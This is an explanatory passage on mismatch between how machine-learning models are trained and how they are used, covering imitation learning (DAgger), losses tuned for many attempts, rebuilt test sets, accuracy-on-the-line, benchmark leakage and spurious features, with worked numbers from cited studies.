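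The two error rates are not directly comparable. A policy that has to cope with recoveries as well as ordinary driving may be wrong more often per state. At 3 per cent, the bound in the first case would be 9 instead of 3. Ross and colleagues nevertheless found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

The method's main drawback is the time it takes from the expert, who has to label states she didn't choose. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Ross and Bagnell's two earlier algorithms, which gradually hand control from the expert to the learner, also have drawbacks. One needs a separate policy for every time step, and the other produces a random mixture of policies, some worse than others.

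### The same fault in text generation

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the correct text before it. When it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output instead. If it writes 7 × 8 = 54 partway through a solution, every later line has to continue from 54, although few training texts contain that mistake.

The per-token loss also weights every token equally. In a solution of 200 tokens, the decisive token, 54, contributes one two-hundredth of the average, the same as a comma. A model can therefore reduce its average loss by predicting routine words a little better, even if it becomes slightly worse at arithmetic.

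Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, treat robot control and text generation as one problem, which they call test-time feedback. They define the shift at step t as the distance between the distribution of states the demonstrator reaches after t steps and the distribution the trained model reaches. For a language model, the state is all the text so far. Unlike the shifts in earlier sections, this one comes entirely from the model's errors, so a perfect copy of the demonstrator would produce no shift.

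Their evidence that validation loss can mislead begins with a simple control problem, of which the following is a small version. A driver corrects two quantities at every step, the car's speed and its position in the lane. Random disturbances have variance 1 for speed and 0.01 for position, and the expert cancels each one completely at the next step. One imitator handles speed perfectly but corrects only 1 per cent of any error in position. Another handles position perfectly but corrects only 70 per cent of any error in speed. These are their average squared differences from the expert's actions over a long run:

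| Imitator | On the expert's states | On its own states |
|---|---|---|
| Neglects lane position | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Under-corrects speed | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The first imitator has the lower validation loss by a factor of nine but does five times as badly in use. The expert never lets the car drift, so the recordings contain only tiny errors in position, and ignoring them barely increases the loss. When the first imitator drives, those errors build up.

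DAgger would correct this, but developers often have only a fixed set of demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. In the example, ordinary gradient descent learns to correct position a hundred times more slowly than it learns to correct speed, because the gradient is proportional to the variance of the input. Their method multiplies each layer's gradient by the inverse covariance of that layer's inputs, with a small term added for stability, so that the model learns rare directions about as fast as common ones. It then passes the result to a standard optimiser such as Adam or Muon. The change matters most in the early layers, because later layers cannot recover lane position if the first layer discards it.

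In simulated walking and running, the change raised the policies' rewards with all four base optimisers tried, although training and validation losses did not consistently improve. On two difficult robot-arm tasks, it raised success rates even though training loss was the same or worse.

For language, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a million maths problems with worked solutions, at eight learning rates. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. AdamW is a common form of Adam. These are the accuracies, in per cent, at four of the rates:

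| Learning rate | GSM8K, AdamW | GSM8K, new method | MATH-500, AdamW | MATH-500, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 72.5 | 68.5 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 0.0002 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 41.6 | 38.6 |
| 0.0005 | 51.6 | 81.9 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| 0.0007 | 14.5 | 78.4 | 42.6 | 45.8 |

The GSM8K columns show accuracy when the prompts ask for worked steps. With AdamW, the higher learning rates gave a lower validation loss but much worse accuracy on GSM8K, so validation loss would have been a poor way to choose a model for that test.

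The new method's clearest benefit is that it tolerates a badly chosen learning rate. Its average gain of 10.8 points on this version of GSM8K comes entirely from the two highest learning rates in the table. Across the other six, it was about 1.3 points worse on average. A developer who tuned the learning rate for each optimiser would have gained 0.9 points from the new method here, 1.0 on MATH-500 and 2.5 on GSM8K without worked steps. These differences are small given standard errors of one to two points.

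Compounding error also doesn't fully explain the collapse. At a learning rate of 0.0005, AdamW had its best score on MATH-500 and one of its worst on GSM8K. The competition problems in MATH-500 usually need longer solutions, so errors that build up from step to step should have hurt MATH-500 more. Some of the damage may come from how the fine-tuned model responds to the GSM8K prompts.

### One answer in training, many in use

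Another mismatch arises when a system generates many answers to each question. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests, and a proof checker can verify each attempted proof. One success is then enough. If the model gets a problem right with probability p on each independent attempt, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

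1 − (1 − p)^N.

Researchers call the average of this over problems pass@N. To train for it directly, a developer can replace the cross-entropy, −ln p, with −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N). The slopes of the two losses with respect to p are −1/p and −N(1 − p)^(N−1)/(1 − (1 − p)^N). Dividing the second by the first gives the weight that the new loss puts on a problem relative to cross-entropy:

Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

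For N = 16, the weight behaves like this:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that one of 16 succeeds | Weight relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 0.0002 |

If the model already solves a problem half the time, 16 attempts will almost certainly include a success, but cross-entropy still pushes p upwards. The new loss gives that problem almost no weight and gives more to harder ones. Unlike a fixed importance weight, this weight falls as the model improves.

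### Longer training, fewer problems solved

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, showed that the difference can reverse the effect of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with cross-entropy on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH data set, teaching it to give the answer without any reasoning. These are its success rates on 500 test problems, in per cent:

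| Passes through the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

Single-attempt success rose throughout, while success with 256 or more attempts fell throughout. The same pattern appeared with the larger Llama-3-70B.

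The cause is overconfidence. Suppose the model has narrowed a type of problem down to two answers, and the first is right 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. For a single attempt, the best strategy is always to give the first answer, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time. With this strategy, 16 attempts also succeed only 60 per cent of the time, because every attempt gives the same answer. A model that gives each answer half the time succeeds on 50 per cent of single attempts, but solves more than 99.99 per cent of problems when given 16 attempts. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that the best policy for many attempts has to limit its confidence in its most probable answer. They also found that this confidence grew with each pass through the data, and that only a small share of the most confident answers were right.

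Minimising cross-entropy does not by itself require such confidence. On unlimited fresh problems of this type, the loss would be lowest if the model gave the two answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts would then be correct in 99.99 per cent of cases. But each training problem has one known answer, so a network that can memorise these answers lowers its loss by becoming nearly certain of them. Ordinary overfitting therefore probably contributes to the decline, even though single-attempt accuracy on the test set kept rising.

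Memorisation is not the whole explanation, though. Near the end of the first pass, Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of a small training step on problems the model had not yet seen. A step on the easiest of these problems worsened the test loss for 256 attempts, even though the model could not yet have memorised them.

Their modified loss is the one derived above. In practice, they also replace any example whose weight falls below a threshold, since the model learns little from a batch full of ignored examples. Models trained this way stayed less confident. They did best when the N in the loss was close to the number of attempts in use, and no single N was best for every number of attempts.

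The decline was much milder when the model learned from solutions with worked reasoning. With cross-entropy, the success rate within 64 attempts rose from 51.2 per cent after one pass through the training data to 61.7 per cent after three, then fell to 60.9 per cent after five. A version of the modified loss reached 64.3 per cent after five passes, but its single-attempt success rate was 7.8 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for cross-entropy.

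Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to write formal proofs one step at a time. Limiting its confidence in each step raised the share of theorems proved in about 4,000 attempts on the MiniF2F benchmark from 37.4 per cent to at most 39.5. Pooling the attempts of five models, each with a different limit, raised the share to 43.6 per cent. The cross-entropy model reached 39.5 per cent with the same total number of attempts, so most of the gain came from using models that searched in different ways.

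### Rewarding the only success

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual objective is the average reward of a single answer. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the best reward among k answers. Each answer gets credit for how much it raises the best reward in the group. If exactly one answer is right, it gets all the credit, but if two are right, neither gets any, because removing either one would leave the best reward unchanged.

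This makes the training signal sparse. The chance that exactly one of k answers is right is kp(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, it is 39 per cent at p = 1/8, but only 7 per cent at p = 0.01 and 3 per cent at p = 0.5. A second version subtracts the group's average credit from every answer's credit. This reduces the noise but changes the objective slightly, to a blend of the best and second-best rewards.

In their main test, Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 13,000 competitive programming problems with k = 8. These are success rates on the validation problems, in per cent:

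| Training objective | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 24.6 | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| Best of 8 | 21.7 | 42.2 | 54.9 |

The model trained for the best of 8 solved more problems in 10 attempts than the other model did in 100. On single attempts it scored about 3 points lower, and about 6 points lower on a separate test set. The trade-off may depend on the rest of the training method. With PPO, a more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithm, the second version solved 21.6 per cent of the validation problems in a single attempt, compared with 20.0 per cent for the average-reward objective, but it did not beat that objective on the test set.

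The gains were smaller on MATH. The 70B model already solved about 90 per cent of the training problems within four attempts, so few groups had exactly one right answer, and these provided little training signal for the special objective. For the 8B model, the best-of-k objectives did slightly better with four attempts during training. The ordinary objective still performed well on the test set, although its success with 16 or 64 attempts declined as training continued.

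### A general rule for the weights

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extend the idea to other ways of using many samples. They describe each one as a function g that turns the chance p of a right answer on one attempt into the chance g(p) that the whole procedure ends with the right answer. Training on −ln g(p) instead of −ln p multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

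p g′(p) / g(p),

where g′ is the slope of g. In reinforcement learning, which maximises success itself rather than its logarithm, the weight is g′(p). With g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^N, the first formula gives the weight that Chen and colleagues used.

Whether an answer wins a majority vote depends on how the other votes split, so Ousherovitch and Tewari use an approximation in which the right answer wins if it gets at least k of the N votes. Let p be the probability that a single sampled answer is right. For N = 8 and k = 4, the reinforcement-learning weight is about 0.2 at p = 0.1, 2.2 at p = 0.5 and 0.2 at p = 0.8, so training concentrates on problems where the vote is likely to be close. The supervised weight is about 3.7, 1.7 and 0.2 at the same values of p. It is largest for the problems that the model is least likely to get right, because the logarithm of the chance of winning changes fastest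 when that chance is small.

When a scoring function picks the best of N answers, the reinforcement-learning weight on each answer is N × F^(N − 1), where F is the share of answers that score lower. With N = 8, an answer better than 90 per cent of the others gets a weight of 3.8, while one better than half of them gets 0.06.

Ousherovitch and Tewari tested these weights on Mistral-7B with MATH problems, after two passes of ordinary training to give the model a reasonable start. Training for success within 64 attempts raised that success rate from 59.8 to 67.6 per cent, but lowered the single-attempt rate from 15.8 to 13.5 per cent. The new model reached 59.3 per cent with 32 attempts, so it needed about half as many samples for nearly the same result.

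The evidence for majority voting is weaker. With 64 votes, the best supervised model got 26.2 per cent against 23.9 for ordinary training, a gap little larger than the standard error of either figure. A model trained for 64 votes got only 24.9. The weights vary more between examples as N grows, which makes training noisier and may cancel the benefit of matching N exactly. With reinforcement learning, a model trained for groups of 4 got the best result for 16 votes, 23.0 per cent against 19.2.

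Training a model for the best of many attempts can also improve its single attempts, if it helps the model escape a mediocre solution. In one experiment, a protein-generating model got a moderate reward for water-soluble sequences, a penalty for intermediate ones and a high reward for a narrow range of water-repelling ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model settled on the moderate reward and averaged 3.2 per sequence. When trained for the best of 8, it produced more failures during training but reached the high reward and averaged 9.8. On a second protein task, where models did not get stuck this way, ordinary training scored higher on single samples (7.3 against 5.7) but lower on the best of 8 (8.3 against 9.4).

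### When the ordinary loss is the better choice

Cross-entropy or average reward is usually preferable when people will use only one answer. In the language experiments, the special objectives typically lowered single-attempt accuracy by two or three points. Pass@N is also useful only if there is a way to recognise a right answer, since 64 diagnoses that include the correct one don't help a patient if no one can tell which it is.

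Even with a reliable checker, the special objectives help little if the model solves nearly every problem or almost none, since few groups then contain exactly one success. The developer should also know roughly how many attempts the model will get, because a model trained for hundreds of attempts does relatively badly with a few. She can avoid some of the damage without changing the loss. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, stopping after one pass through the data instead of four would have raised success in about 4,000 attempts from 63.0 to 82.5 per cent. A developer would have found this by measuring validation success with the number of attempts she planned to use.

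For models that act over many steps, the per-step loss is good enough when runs are short or mistakes are easy to correct. With e = 0.01, even the policy that never recovers averages only about half a mistake in 10 steps. DAgger is most useful when runs are long, an expert can label the learner's states, and recovery is possible.

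## Measuring mismatch with fresh test sets

As the blood test example showed, a validation set split at random from the training data cannot reveal a distribution gap, because it also comes from P. A single held-out set from Q cannot isolate the effect of the gap either. If a model gets 1 per cent of its training examples wrong and 10 per cent of cases from Q wrong, the difference could arise because the cases are new to the model, because they come from a different population, or both.

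### Two held-out sets

Andrew Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, separates the sampling gap from the distribution gap with a second held-out set. His example is a cat detector for a phone app, trained mostly on pictures from the internet. The developer holds out a "training dev" set from the training mixture and a "dev" set made up only of users' phone pictures. If the error is 1 per cent on the training examples, 1.5 per cent on the training dev set and 10 per cent on the dev set, the sampling gap is 0.5 points and the distribution gap is 8.5 points. Doubling the number of internet pictures would mostly reduce the sampling gap.

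Other combinations of errors, in per cent, lead to different decisions:

| Training examples | Held out, same source | Held out, target | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | Sampling gap |
| 1 | 1.5 | 10 | Distribution gap |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | Poor fit even to the training data |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | Poor fit and a distribution gap |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | Sampling gap; the target is easier for the model |

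Neither held-out set has to be large. With 1,000 pictures in each, the 8.5-point gap has a standard error of about one point.

A large distribution gap doesn't prove that better training data would close it, since the target cases may be harder for anyone. In the lecture *Bias and variance with mismatched data distributions*, Ng adds human error rates to the comparison. The last row of the table comes from his example of a speech recogniser for cars. People made errors on 4 per cent of general speech and 6 per cent of speech recorded in a car. The recogniser also had a 6 per cent error rate in the car, despite its 10 per cent error rate on general speech.

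When the gap is real, Ng recommends examining about 100 cases from the target set to find what the mistakes have in common. If most of the recordings that a speech recognizer gets wrong contain engine noise, the developer can record more speech in cars or add car noise to quiet recordings. Artificial data can introduce its own mismatch. A video game might supply 100,000 realistic pictures of cars but contain only 20 designs, and a detector can overfit to those 20. A random held-out sample would contain the same designs, so the developer would have to hold out whole designs to detect the overfitting.

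### Splitting by time and by site

Often no data from Q exist yet, because the model will be used next year or in a hospital that has not bought it. The developer can still imitate the change by splitting her data by whatever she expects to differ, such as the year or the hospital.

In a split by time, the model is trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. This suits a model that will keep receiving data from the same sources, such as a bank's fraud filter. In FMoW-WILDS, a satellite-image benchmark, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. A random split would let the model learn from 2018 images before being tested on 2017 ones, whereas a deployed system cannot learn from future data.

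A split by site keeps every case from some sites out of training, which suits a model that will be used at new sites. The wildlife benchmark iWildCam-WILDS tests on automatic cameras that supplied no training pictures, and Camelyon17-WILDS tests a tumour detector on tissue from an unseen hospital. If a model will only be used with the cameras it was trained on, this split will usually underestimate its performance. A model that will be sold to new hospitals for years needs a test set split by both site and time, with later cases from unseen sites.

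In a site split, precision depends more on the number of sites than on the number of cases. Suppose a model scores 95, 93, 91, 88 and 70 per cent at five held-out hospitals. The average is 87.4 per cent, but its standard error as an estimate for hospitals in general is about 4.5 points, and a million more images from the same five hospitals would not reduce it. A time split is similarly limited because it measures only one past change. The next change may be larger, so a deployed model still needs the drift detectors described earlier.

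### Rebuilding ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade. Many suspected that the steady progress was partly adaptive overfitting to those test sets. Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny pictures, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

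The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the same parent collection and matched the keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the pictures, as students had for the original dataset. For ImageNet, the team took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed each class, using nearly the same instructions and screen layout as the original project, and kept 10,000 photographs.

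Every model did worse on the new pictures. These are the accuracies of six of them, in per cent:

| Model | Data set | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| Best model | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

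Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test set. Chance could explain about one point of these drops. The ImageNet drop equaled roughly five years of progress on the benchmark.

Yet the models' ranking hardly changed on the new test sets. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell only to third. Each one-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set. If the progress had come from tuning to the old pictures, these gains should have shrunk on the new sets, and the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, which is a distribution gap.

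They tested this reading by changing how they chose the pictures. Each photograph had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. From one pool of candidates, they built three test sets of correctly labelled photographs:

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
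| Take any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take those with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best convolutional network and the weakest one after AlexNet. A data-cleaning detail that few papers would report could therefore account for the whole drop.

The matching was also imperfect. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that selection frequencies can't be measured exactly, and that matching on noisy measurements biases the new set. Suppose that every photograph has a true frequency of either 0.6 or 0.9, and that three-quarters of the old test set are 0.9s while three-quarters of the raw Flickr pool are 0.6s. Among photographs that 8 of 10 workers picked, the true frequency averages about 0.85 for those from the old test set but only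 0.70 for those from the pool, because more of the pool's photographs reached 8 by luck. The new set is therefore harder even though the measured frequencies match. This criticism changes the conclusion about how fragile the classifiers are, but it supports the view that the pictures changed.

The retest couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's old score by the same amount, because that would also have preserved the ranking. Distinguishing this from the effect of a change in the pictures requires a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

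### The Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, had been producing such pairs of test sets for years. It splits each test set into a public part, whose score entrants see after every submission, and a private part, whose score stays hidden until the competition ends. The split is normally random, so a model that scores better on the public part than on the private part does so either by chance or because it has adapted to the public part.

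In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private test scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 percentage points, and public scores did not tend to be higher. Five competitions had larger differences. The one with the largest difference had a non-random split between public and private test data. The others had test sets that were effectively very small, such as 90 public cases or 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

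Some adaptation did occur. Among the top tenth of submissions, the public score was sometimes better than the private one, and gaps too large to be due to chance were more common than among first attempts. But the effects were typically below one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

Luck inflates scores much less when the test set is large. The most popular of these competitions had about 250,000 public test cases and 35,000 submissions. If every submission had a true accuracy of 70 per cent and the chance errors in their scores were independent, the standard error of each score would be about 0.09 percentage points, and the highest of the 35,000 scores would be about four standard errors too high, or 0.4 points. With 90 test cases, the highest score would be almost 20 points too high.

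The Kaggle study rules out a large effect from test-set reuse under random splits, and the ImageNet experiment shows that a small change in the data can lower accuracy by more than ten points. When a respected model fails on new data, the source of the data is therefore now a better first explanation than test-set reuse, provided that the old test set was large and its answers stayed out of the training data.

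### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether scores on P generally predict scores on Q, as they had for ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. For each pair of populations, they plotted every model's accuracy on Q against its accuracy on P.

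They used a probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the value on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. So 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100 per cent, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how a straight line could arise on this scale. Give each classifier a skill s and each picture a difficulty t, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − t), where Φ is the area under the bell curve up to that point. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the classifier's accuracy is

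Φ((s − m)/√(1 + v)).

Its probit score is the expression inside the outer brackets, which is a linear function of s. Two test sets with different m and v give two linear functions of the same s, so the score on one set is a linear function of the score on the other. A harder test set lowers the line, and one with more varied difficulty flattens it.

The observed fits were very close. R² is the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for:

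| Training population | Test population | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
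| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

In the cases tested systematically, longer training, different settings and more data from P moved models along the line but not off it. For these shifts, further training on P improves performance on Q, although a gap remains. A gap between performance on P and on Q is therefore not enough to show overfitting caused by mismatch.

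The ImageNet retest's slopes above 1 in ordinary percentages are weaker evidence against adaptive overfitting than they first appeared, because they partly reflect the ceiling at 100 per cent. On the probit scale, later fits to the two rebuilt test sets have slopes of about 0.84 and 0.95. The Kaggle evidence doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

Some shifts did not fit the pattern. Tumour detectors with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50 to 95 per cent at the new one, and averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures gave an R² of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures. Prior training on other data sometimes moved models to a different line.

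### Accuracy on the wrong line

The line can even slope downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong labels in the training data with input features that are irrelevant to the label.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. They flipped some of the training labels at random, coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, and trained each network until it fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. The test digits had correct labels, and their colour was a weaker predictor of the label. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on the training population also did better on the test digits, but when many were wrong, those networks did worse on the test digits.

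They repeated the test with more than 400 networks on satellite images, using a version of the data in which the region partly predicted the label. The relation was negative when half of the labels were subject to noise and the networks fitted them all. It was positive without the noise. It was also positive, though weaker, when training stopped before the networks had fitted every wrong label.

A small linear example shows the mechanism. One useful feature adds +1 or −1 to a model's score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. To fit wrong labels, the model has also put weights of 0.05 on 100 irrelevant features. In the training population these vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so together they add noise of about 0.25 to the score and almost never change an answer. If each irrelevant feature shifts by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score when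 the model is used, the score drops by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5. Positive cases then score about −1.5 instead of +1, while negative cases stay right, so accuracy on a balanced population falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 50.

More data can make this worse. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a training set of 10,000 examples contains 100 wrong labels and a set of a million contains 10,000. Fitting more wrong labels can spread weight over more irrelevant features. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiment, larger noisy training sets raised accuracy on P but lowered it on Q.

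These experiments show that the reversal can happen, but they don't show how common it is, because they used heavy noise and a deliberately built-in misleading link. They do give a practical reason to stop training early when labels are unreliable.

### Benchmarks that cannot show the failure

The frequency of the upward line may be misleading. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks for spurious features do not change those features enough to hurt a model that relies on them. This would explain why plain ERM often outperforms methods built to remove spurious features on these benchmarks.

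Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95 per cent of training pictures. A model that uses only the background scores 95 per cent on them, while one that uses the animal's shape scores 90 per cent on any set of pictures. If the benchmark's pictures come from another country but the background still matches in 93 per cent of them, the background model again scores higher, 93 to 90. A test set will expose that model's reliance on the background only if the background matches in less than 90 per cent of its pictures.

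In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on an association that can break. Under those conditions, the strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data should disappear, but most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show it. A later version of the abstract recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an old association. The criticism applies to what people infer from a benchmark. If next year's satellite images resemble the test images, the correlation is good news for a satellite model, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform if the association broke.

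An average can also hide a reversal within a single test set. If a better model gains 10 points on 45 per cent of the cases and loses 2 on the rest, its overall score rises by 3.4 points even though it does worse on most of the test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such groups and found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which higher accuracy on P went with lower accuracy on Q. A search for bad subsets will turn up some by chance, so it matters that theirs were also coherent in content. A developer who knows which groups matter should report accuracy for each.

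### Estimating accuracy without labels

Checking whether accuracy on P and Q follows a line normally requires labels for inputs from Q. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between two networks, the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, can be used instead and measured without labels. When accuracy on P and Q followed a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept.

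In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Train a varied set of networks on P.
2. Measure how often pairs of them agree, on held-out inputs from P and on unlabelled inputs from Q.
3. Convert the figures to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. Use that line to convert each network's known accuracy on P into an estimate for Q.

For the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 80 per cent accuracy on the old test set has a probit score of 0.842, so its estimated score on the new one is 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71 per cent. The line fitted to real labels gives 69 per cent. Where agreement followed a line, Baek and colleagues' full method had an average error of 2 percentage points or less.

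A poor fit is a sign that the estimate is unreliable. For the tumour detectors, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so a developer could have seen the problem without any labels. The method also needs neural networks. Other kinds of model, such as random forests, often had agreement lines too, but their slope and height did not match those of the accuracy lines.

Agreement between networks can reveal a shift that makes them err in different ways, but even when the fit is good, it can't reveal one that makes them all make the same errors. In the earlier example of swapped cat and dog labels, the networks would agree exactly as before, though all of them would be wrong.

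Earlier theory linking agreement to accuracy required calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. *ODP-Bench* (2025) suggests that agreement can be useful without calibration. Agreement ranked models better on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, than on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of objects, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926, even though calibration was much worse on RxRx1. Rank correlation only measures whether the order is right, so it would not change if every estimated accuracy were 20 points too high.

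### When the test leaks into training

Kaggle's entrants never saw the answers to the test cases. Developers of language models have less protection, because they train on text from the web, where many test problems and solutions are public. If a model has memorised a share c of a test and gets a share a of the other problems right, it scores

c + (1 − c)a.

With c = 0.2 and a = 0.6, the score is 68 per cent instead of 60. Since c varies between models, leakage can change their ranking as well as their scores.

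In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found both leakage and faulty marking. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and automated tests mark the models' solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) and *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) describe the findings.

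The two faults shift scores in opposite directions, but they don't simply cancel out. A test that rejects most correct solutions favours a model that has memorised the expected one. Models near the top of the ranking have already solved the sound tasks, so further gains may reflect memorisation more than skill.

Newly written problems offer a more direct check. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 1,200 school word problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems. The strongest models' scores dropped little. Memorisation had inflated some scores, but it did not account for most of the models' performance.

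## Features and goals that fit the training data but fail elsewhere

A fresh test set can show that a model fails on new data, but not why training produced the rule that fails. Often two rules fit the training examples equally well, such as "cows have this shape" and "cows stand on grass". The training loss then does not favour the intended rule, and more data from P will not help, because both rules fit that data too. The unintended rule can even have the lower loss, in which case better optimisation makes the model worse in use.

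### A shortcut with the better score

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced a data set called Colored MNIST that shows the second case. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the recipe. The label records whether a handwritten digit is below 5, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label at a rate that differs between two training sets of 30,000 images and a test set of 10,000. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a rule that uses only shape and a rule that uses only colour:

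| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour | 80 | 90 | 10 |

When shape and colour indicate different labels in the pooled training data, colour is right about 65 per cent of the time. A model given both therefore does best in training by following colour, which makes it 85 per cent accurate there but only 10 per cent accurate on the test set. Following colour would also score best on held-out images from the training sets.

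### Why a perfect feature can still lose

The model relies on colour here partly because shape is unreliable. But models also rely on backgrounds even when the animal's shape would always give the right answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found two reasons for this by studying linear classifiers.

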